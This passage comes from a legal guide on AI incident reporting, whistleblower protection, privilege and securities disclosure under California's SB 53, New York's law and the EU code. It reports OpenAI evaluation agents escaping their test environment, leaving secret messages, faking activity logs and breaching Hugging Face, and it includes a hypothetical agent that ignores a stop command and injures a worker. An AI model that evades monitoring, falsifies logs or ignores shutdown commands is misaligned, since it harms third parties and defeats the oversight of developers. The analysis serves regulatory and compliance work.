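| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one did |
| California and New York, with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
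| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code, death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

SB 53 does not define "discovery." A company could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when someone concludes that the event was one. The state could answer that the company discovered it as soon as an employee knew the facts, because the law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn on the job.

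New York leaves less room for that argument. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights the state's "reasonable belief" standard as a difference from California. Under that standard, the 72 hours can run while the company's lawyers are still debating. The EU code is similar. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The simplest policy is to apply New York's test to every American filing.

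The 24-hour notice goes to an authority that can respond to the danger, such as the police. This may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. SB 53 is unclear on whether the notice replaces the 15-day report, so a company should file both.

A California report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation is not a good reason to miss the deadline.

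European reports take more work. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), even if they have not signed the code of practice. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

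### One incident under every regime

Suppose Alder sells warehouse companies an agent, a version of its model that carries out long tasks alone. In June 2027 the agent injures a worker in Rotterdam. The times below are in San Francisco time.

| Date | What happens | Effect on deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 3, 11 p.m. | The agent ignores a stop command and keeps a conveyor running, which crushes a worker's hand | None, because Alder does not know |
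| Friday, June 4, 9 a.m. | The warehouse emails Alder's support desk that the agent was running the conveyor when it injured the worker | EU report due June 19 |
| Monday, June 7, 2 p.m. | An engineer reads the logs and sees that the agent received the command and ignored it | New York report due June 10 at 2 p.m.; California report due June 22 |
| Monday, June 7, 4 p.m. | The engineer finds the same fault in agents at 11 warehouses in California and New York; Alder shuts them down by 5 p.m. | Emergency notice due June 8 at 4 p.m. |
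| Tuesday, June 8, 10 a.m. | Alder notifies public safety agencies in both states | Emergency deadline met |
| Wednesday, June 9 | Alder's safety committee decides that this was a loss of control | New York's deadline stays June 10 |
| Thursday, June 10, 11 a.m. | Alder reports to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office | All first reports on time; EU update due by July 8 |

Alder has to report the injury to California even though it happened in the Netherlands, because SB 53 does not require the harm to occur in the state. New York's law applies because the model also operates there. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit as New York, so Alder files in both states at the same time.

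Alder has reason to send a short notice, even though it could argue that its emergency duty ended when it shut down the other agents. It discovered the danger an hour before the shutdown, and the notice would take little effort.

If the warehouse had written in its Friday email that the agent ignored a stop command, Alder would arguably have had enough facts for a reasonable belief at 9 a.m. that day. New York's deadline would then have passed at 9 a.m. on Monday, five hours before the engineer opened the logs. Support staff therefore need a rule that any message mentioning an injury goes to an on-call lawyer, including on weekends.

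### Confidential summaries of internal use

Incident reports cover harm or deception that has already occurred. The summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use can give the state some warning. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that companies often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

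SB 53 requires companies to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months by default, but does not specify what the summaries must contain. A useful summary would identify the unreleased models that staff are using, describe what those models can access, and give the test results and any changes since the last filing. A company that has made no assessment may have nothing to send, but it could then be in breach of its framework, which must cover these risks.

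Alder becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, so it should file its first summary by March 31. If its staff begin using a much stronger model on April 2 and Alder files the next summary on June 30, the state will learn about that model 89 days after staff began using it. Alder can avoid this delay by sending an early update.

### What stays out of public records

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries, and protected employee reports from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

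Other officials may still see the exempt information. The office and the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. SB 53's list of reports they may share omits internal-use summaries, but New York's includes them, so a summary filed in New York may reach more officials than the same summary filed in California. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

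New York's exemption also contains an apparent drafting mistake. It covers internal-use assessments filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the legislature's purpose is clear.

Public records exemptions cover only the government's copies, so a plaintiff in a lawsuit can still ask the company for its own records. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year, starting on January 1, 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an entry describes.

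A voluntary report is less clearly protected. SB 53 exempts a report "of a critical safety incident," so someone could argue that the exemption does not cover a report of an event outside the four categories. Before sending such a report, a company should mark any trade secrets and ask the office how it will treat the document.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took place during tests of the hacking skills of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model for internal research only. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had turned off certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Many copies of the models worked as agents.

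The agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI learned about the problem in stages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
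|---|---|
| Late May | Agents gained indirect internet access, and OpenAI saw models escaping the test environment but let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | Agents caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI cut off their access and deleted their messages |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| By July 21 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that attackers had already used them |
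| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a full report |

The late May entry also draws on Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement came a week after Hugging Face's. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had been unaware of the attack for several days.

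The reporting deadline can depend heavily on what "discovering" means. If the escapes themselves had been reportable, 15 days from May 26 would have ended on June 10, before the attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen days from July 4 would have ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

### Whether SB 53 really excluded the attack

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

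That conclusion is sound for three of the four categories. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports of death or injury, so the categories for loss of control and stolen weights do not apply. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

Whether the deception category applies is harder to decide. Mission Local reported that, according to METR's investigation, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Using a message board that staff have not noticed may not be deceptive, but faking a log looks like a deceptive technique. It would count if the agents did it to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, but might not if they did it only to get a better test score.

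OpenAI could rely on the exception for evaluations, since the attack happened during one. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," which here means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, and in its report it described the models' actions as "unintended." Some of the earlier activity also happened while OpenAI was training a model, when the exception would be even harder to use. OpenAI's best reply is that a hacking test with safeguards off encourages a model to get past controls, and that faking logs is part of hacking.

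The last requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Hundreds of agents coordinating a real attack without human direction is good evidence of increased risk. But breaking into one company does not show that a model could cause $1 billion in damage, and SB 53 does not specify what the increase should be measured against.

The statute's text therefore permits the state's conclusion but does not require it. In the quoted answer, Snow did not identify which requirement was missing, and the answer does not bind a court or the attorney general, who had announced an investigation. A company in the same position should consider filing a short report of the facts, with a statement that the company does not concede the incident qualifies. Failing to file a required report can cost up to $1 million, while filing an unnecessary one takes some staff time and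 may sacrifice some confidentiality.

European law may have covered the attack more clearly. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about it, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty comes partly from the internal research model, which carried out much of the attack. Constantin questioned whether Europe's rules cover that model, since OpenAI had never put it on the market. If the model had acted without GPT-5.6 Sol, the duty to report would have been harder to establish.

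### What OpenAI and lawmakers proposed

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

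Even if SB 53 were extended to earlier stages, the July attack would not have been clearly reportable, because most of the existing categories would still require injury or catastrophic damage. A reporting duty that used OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would have covered the attack. But that definition would not cover agents that broke into only OpenAI's own systems, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, because they would not have bypassed a third party's controls. It also would not clearly cover agents that take over a website without touching confidential information.

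Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from new competitors. OpenAI made a similar point when it opposed state requirements in 2025, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. Kimura accepted that the rules might still be necessary. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to large frontier developers, as they did with most of SB 53.

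On September 3, Senator Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and other lawmakers went further than better reporting and called for frontier companies to slow AI development. AB 1, the California bill from December, would not require the state to wait for an incident.

### Whether to disclose more than the law requires

OpenAI's decision to disclose the attack seems to have earned it some trust. Delangue said Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Disclosing the attack also let OpenAI describe it in its own words and correct its account as it learned more. In *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, Washenko (2026) welcomed the transparency but wrote that real trust in the company's people would be better.

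The case is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it seems, because silence was probably not realistic. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was likely to trace it eventually. A better comparison is a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Reuters revealed it in September, so OpenAI lost the chance to explain it first, and readers had reason to wonder what else the company had left out.

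Disclosure also gives plaintiffs evidence. Courts generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against it, so OpenAI's acknowledgment that earlier signals could have prevented the breach may help a plaintiff argue that the harm was foreseeable and that OpenAI was careless. The attorney general's November lawsuit relies heavily on the Hugging Face attack.

The law offers some protection, but not for the most damaging facts. In California, a plaintiff cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent. That rule would cover the monitoring OpenAI added afterward, but not its decision to let the evaluation continue in May. A plaintiff also cannot use a company's expression of sympathy after an accident as evidence of liability, but can use an admission of fault in the same letter. Alder could therefore tell the Rotterdam worker that it is sorry about the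 injury, but the rule would not protect a statement such as "our agent should have stopped."

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing." SB 53 has no such sentence. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Neither provision would prevent a plaintiff from using the facts underlying a report.

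A company should tell victims promptly, since they may need to protect themselves, and give the public the facts it has confirmed. It can wait until investigators have finished to explain why the incident happened, as long as its first announcement does not imply that the account is complete. If Alder writes on June 10 that it "acted immediately," a plaintiff will point to the email that went unanswered from Friday to Monday. "We shut down the other agents within an hour of finding the fault" is more precise, but Alder should also disclose when it received the first warning.

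Companies should also state the limits of any outside investigation they cite as independent confirmation. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research covered only June 26 through July 13 and did not examine how well the company had responded. OpenAI may have had good reasons for those limits, but readers who don't know about them may assume that the investigators also examined the warnings in May.

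## Handling employee reports, internal records and privilege

To prove that a company misdescribed its safety practices, an opponent has to compare what the company published with what its staff knew. Most evidence of what they knew is in test logs, chat messages and employees' memories. That evidence is more important because of SB 53's good-faith exception, which depends on what the company knew when it made the statement. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more often than the public knew.

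An employee can tell the state about internal records that the state doesn't know exist. If the company handles that employee's first complaint well, it may be able to correct its own error before learning of it from a subpoena.

### Who SB 53 protects

The California Legislature protected employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for biological weapons capabilities, but not a salesperson who hears about a failed test. It is less clear whether an engineer who trains a model but does not assess its risks qualifies. Contractors are outside the definition. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

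A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. A report of a violation has no minimum level of harm, so a tester can report a false refusal rate in a system card even if the error endangered nobody. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, but that is true only of reports about danger.

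The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports. The protection also does not cover reports to journalists, which matters because insiders have often gone to them first. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, counted sixteen cases of anonymous insiders and found that most reached the public through the press.

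These rules apply to frontier developers of every size. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge.

### Running the anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give anyone who reports through its anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

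The company has to reply to people it cannot identify, so an ordinary suggestion box cannot meet these requirements. Alder, the hypothetical developer, could use an outside service that gives each reporter a case number and a private mailbox. Alder should open the channel to all staff and contractors, because checking whether a reporter is covered would require asking who they are.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result might be entitled to use the channel but have no protection under SB 53 if the company learns their name and fires them. Anonymity matters most to that person, and companies now have better tools for identifying anonymous reporters. AIWI describes how OpenAI, looking for the source of a leak, built a version of ChatGPT that could compare news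 reports with internal messages and documents. Alder should prohibit any search of this kind to identify people who use the channel.

From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employee reports that leaves out names. An employee whose company ignores a warning can take the warning to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

### Proving retaliation

A covered employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If Alder fires a tester eight days after a report and cites poor performance, it will need reviews from before the report that describe the problem.

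The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, an engineer, accuses xAI of firing him in September 2025 before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. In the complaint, Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim says Elon Musk's public warnings led him to expect the company to take AI risks seriously. These are allegations. SB 53 was not in force in September 2025, so Kim must rely on other laws.

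SB 53 would also not have covered some disputes that arose after it took effect. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whichever account is true, child safety is ordinarily outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

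### How the other whistleblower laws compare

California's older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, fills much of the gap because it protects every employee, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. The older law covers reports of legal violations, so it protects an Alder salesperson who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency, with the same burden of proof. The salesperson would have less protection for warning about a danger that breaks no law. New York's general whistleblower statute covers such warnings if the danger to the public is substantial and specific.

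| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Court orders, attorney's fees, remedies under other state laws |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of any law or regulation | Damages, attorney's fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
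| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and related offenses | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Violations of securities law | Reinstatement, double back pay, a possible award |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal law; some substantial dangers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

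The two federal securities laws matter when a false safety claim also misleads investors. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. If it collects $20 million, the award is between $2 million and $6 million, so an employee may have a strong reason to report to the SEC as well as to California.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Office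 of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft, also has a section on retaliation.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The bill protects a warning about danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond," so an employer could cite almost any response as a defense. It also omits violations of state law, so an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. Nor does it cover people who work for outside evaluators such as METR, who may be the first to see that a developer has left out bad results.

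AI companies have opposed whistleblower provisions in AI laws, arguing that such protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. That objection is weak against SB 53, which protects reports to officials and managers and exempts employee reports from public records requests. It is stronger against Gitau and colleagues' proposal to protect public disclosure when other channels fail.

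### Agreements that silence staff

A company can ask employees to keep model weights and research plans secret. But SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents covered employees from making reports the law protects. It also bars them from making a contract that prevents reports protected by section 1102.5. An agreement can violate these rules even if nobody has tried to report anything.

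OpenAI's former exit agreements are the industry's best-documented example of restricting what former employees can say. Departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause requiring them to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever," so they could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage of the agreements. According to AIWI, it removed the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from them unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

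In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, according to ThePrint. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that they also alleged employees had to waive whistleblower awards, and that they asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman about the same agreements on August 1. The SEC has announced no outcome.

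Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the laws that the whistleblowers' lawyers cited, including SEC Rule 21F-17(a). The rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss their interviews without permission from company lawyers. The SEC did not know of any witness whom the warning had stopped from reporting to it.

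A non-disparagement agreement may restrict a former employee's public criticism of the company. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes Meta's position that a former employee who voluntarily signed such an agreement must follow it. A company can defend the agreement as part of a bargain for severance pay, but in California it cannot use one to stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. SB 53 does not otherwise protect public criticism, so a safety researcher who signs may be free to take concerns to the attorney general but not to a reporter.

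Alder can put this in every confidentiality and exit agreement:

> Nothing in this agreement limits your right to report a concern to a government agency, give it documents as the law allows, or accept an award. You do not need Alder's permission, and you do not have to tell us.

### Why copying a lawyer does not make a test secret

Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a lawyer that a safeguard failed 22 times and asks whether the company must disclose it, the email is probably privileged, but an opponent can still ask the engineer directly about the failures.

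Developers run safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and to follow their own frameworks. They would do so whether or not they needed legal advice, so copying a lawyer on the email or writing "privileged" at the top does not make the results privileged, and it can make the company look worse. The US Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails to claim privilege, and in 2025 a federal judge criticized Google's misuse of privilege.

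In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand its report on a 2019 data breach to the people suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Capital One's outside lawyers had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

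Target had more success after its own data breach in 2013 by running two investigations. One team worked out what had happened for business reasons, while another helped the company's lawyers prepare for litigation. A court let Target keep most of the second team's work confidential. An AI developer should likewise have its engineers repeat the failed test and fix the model as ordinary work, while its lawyers separately investigate who knew what and whether the company broke the law.

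A company can lose privilege by arguing that it acted in good faith. If Alder defends a false claim by saying that its lawyers approved the system card, the other side can ask to see what the lawyers wrote, including any warnings. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a defendant who testified that he thought his conduct was lawful would waive privilege over his conversations with his lawyers on that subject. California's courts are somewhat more protective. In *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), the state's Supreme Court found no waiver because the company had not relied on the content of its lawyers' advice.

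Alder should therefore build its good-faith defense on test records and on the engineers who checked each sentence, and decide early whether it will ever cite legal advice. In a retaliation case, Alder may likewise have to disclose its lawyers' work if they ran the investigation into the employee's complaint and Alder argues that the investigation was proper.

### When the company must preserve evidence

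The duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably foreseeable, which may be months before a subpoena arrives. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack 70 days earlier, on July 21, and a lawsuit was plainly foreseeable by then.

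OpenAI deleted its agents' messages on July 4, after they caused an outage in an internal system. If OpenAI knew only about the outage, it may have had no duty to keep them. But those messages could have helped explain the attack that followed, so a company should copy an agent's messages before removing them from a live system.

Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, the general counsel should send a written notice, called a litigation hold, to everyone who may have relevant records. The company must also turn off automatic deletion. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a judge found in 2023 that Google had wrongly left employees to decide which chats to keep, and told jurors they could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. An AI developer's hold also has to cover model versions, safeguard settings and agents' logs, since nobody can repeat a test without them.

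SB 53's five-year retention rule for redacted material does not cover most of these records. Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue under the UCL, so Alder should keep the evidence behind every public safety claim for at least that long, even when it expects no dispute.

### One memo, from receipt to correction

On October 18, 2027, Alder published a system card stating that its model, with safeguards on, gave dangerous answers to 4 of 400 biological weapons requests. Alder's framework allows no more than 8. On November 8, an anonymous employee sent a memo through the internal channel explaining that the test used a new filter that Alder never installed on the service customers use. With the old filter, the model gave 22 dangerous answers. The employee had told the head of product about this on October 20, five days before Alder repeated the claim in an updated card.

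| Date | What Alder does | Can an opponent get the record? |
|---|---|---|
| November 8 | A lawyer acknowledges the memo through the channel and sends a litigation hold | The memo, probably yes |
| November 9 | Engineers repeat the test on the live service and get 22 dangerous answers | Yes |
| November 9 | Outside lawyers start interviewing staff about who knew | Interview notes, probably not |
| November 10 | Engineers install the new filter and confirm the lower figure; sales staff stop using the card | Yes |
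| November 11 | Outside lawyers advise the board on liability | No, unless Alder relies on the advice |
| November 12 | Alder publishes a correction | It is already public |
| December 8 | The reporter receives the first monthly update | Probably yes |
| By December 31 | Officers and directors receive the report and Alder's response, except the head of product if that person is an officer | Probably yes, apart from legal advice |

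The lawyer should not ask who wrote the memo. The monthly update may end up in court, so it should describe what Alder found and did, and leave out the lawyers' opinions.

The correction can be short:

> On October 18 we reported 4 dangerous answers to 400 requests. That test used a filter we had not installed for customers. With the filter customers were using, there were 22 dangerous answers, above the limit of 8 in our safety framework. We installed the tested filter on November 10.

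Alder might defend the October 18 card as an honest mistake, though it would have to explain why nobody compared the filters. The October 25 card is much harder to defend, because the head of product had known about the error since October 20. Alder also violated its framework for 23 days, and the good-faith exception does not cover that. SB 53 does not require Alder to report the violation to the attorney general, but it must not claim that it complied throughout.

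### When counsel must go to the board

Suppose the head of product wants to wait for the next model before correcting the card. The company's lawyers represent the company, not its executives. If a lawyer knows that an executive's action, or refusal to act, breaks the law and is likely to cause the company substantial injury, California's Rule of Professional Conduct 1.13 ordinarily requires the lawyer to take the matter to a higher authority within the company, including the board if necessary.

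A $1 million penalty alone might not be a substantial injury to a company with $520 million in revenue, but hospitals and banks may be relying on the false figure, and their claims could cost far more. Alder's general counsel should therefore go to the chief executive and, if that fails, to the board. A written summary of the facts and the decision needed is safer than a passing remark because it provides later evidence that the directors knew.

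Lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC, or a company that has filed to sell shares to the public, must report credible evidence of a material securities violation to the company's chief legal officer. The officer must investigate, and if the company does not respond appropriately, the lawyers must report the evidence to the board or one of its committees.

If Alder's board also refuses to correct the card, the general counsel can urge it to reconsider, or resign. California's confidentiality rules generally forbid counsel from telling the attorney general. They allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent a crime likely to cause death or serious injury, but publishing a false system card may not be a crime, and the danger may come from a model rather than from a criminal act. The American Bar Association's model rules, versions of which many other states follow, are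 broader and allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, whether or not a crime is involved. SB 53 does not mention lawyers, so a general counsel in California should get independent legal advice before assuming that its whistleblower protections override the duty of confidentiality.

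## Keeping safety disclosures consistent with what investors are told

A false system card can mislead people who buy the company's shares as well as people who use its models, and the investors' losses may be far larger than any penalty under SB 53. If a company worth $500 billion loses 10 percent of its value when the truth comes out, its shareholders lose $50 billion, and some of them can sue to recover their losses.

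### How a safety document reaches investors

Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission's general antifraud rule, covers misleading statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of securities. The statement need not mention shares or appear in a financial document. In *In re Carter-Wallace Securities Litigation* (1998), investors sued over a drug company's advertisements in medical journals. A federal appeals court held that the rule could cover the advertisements, because market analysts might use detailed drug information to value the company. The investors later lost because they could not show that the company knew its claims were misleading.

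A system card is at least as useful to an analyst as a drug advertisement, because it describes what the company's main product can do and what might delay its release. Investor disclosures can also create risk under AI safety law. California's attorney general could rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements if a developer understates a catastrophic risk in a prospectus.

### Fraud and errors in offering documents

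To win under Rule 10b-5, an investor has to prove that the company made a materially misleading statement and either knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. The investor must also have relied on the statement in buying or selling, and lost money because of it. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance when shares are widely traded, on the theory that the market price reflects public information, so a shareholder can sue over a misleading statement in a system card without having read it.

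Under *Basic*, a court decides whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 0.1 percent chance of a $200 billion loss is an expected loss of $200 million, so a company should not leave out a catastrophic risk just because it is unlikely.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter but covers only the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The company is liable for a material error even if it was honest and careful. Directors, underwriters and the officers who sign the document can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably.

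| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities | The registration statement |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Not required for the company |
| Reliance | Required, but presumed for widely traded shares | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The defendant can reduce damages by proving another cause |
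| Private companies | Covered | Not covered without a registered offering |

Securities law applies before a company lists its shares, though private companies sometimes assume otherwise. In April 2025, for example, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping-app company called Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did much of the work by hand.

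Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, sells 7 percent of its shares privately in March 2027 and gives the buyer its new system card. The card still falsely states that independent biologists tested the model. A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail, since the writer made an honest mistake. But California's securities law lets a buyer sue over a material misstatement in a sale without proving reliance, and to avoid liability the seller must show that it used reasonable care. Alder would struggle to show this because the writer did not check the statement.

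### Opinions, and risks that have already happened

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how section 11 treats opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect.

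The investors alleged that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of the contracts. The Court said the importance of such a warning would depend on context. One junior lawyer's doubts would not make an opinion misleading if six senior colleagues had approved the practice. Similarly, a developer that believes its model is low-risk does not have to mention every researcher who disagrees. But if the head of the team that ran the main test disagrees, investors would expect to be told.

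Risk factors, the section of a filing that warns investors what might go wrong, may mislead readers if they say something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over that statement, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

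In 2023 the same court went further, holding that Facebook might have misled investors by describing the misuse of users' data as a possibility after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already misused it. The investors did not have to show that Facebook knew the misuse would hurt its business. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

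### The SolarWinds website statement

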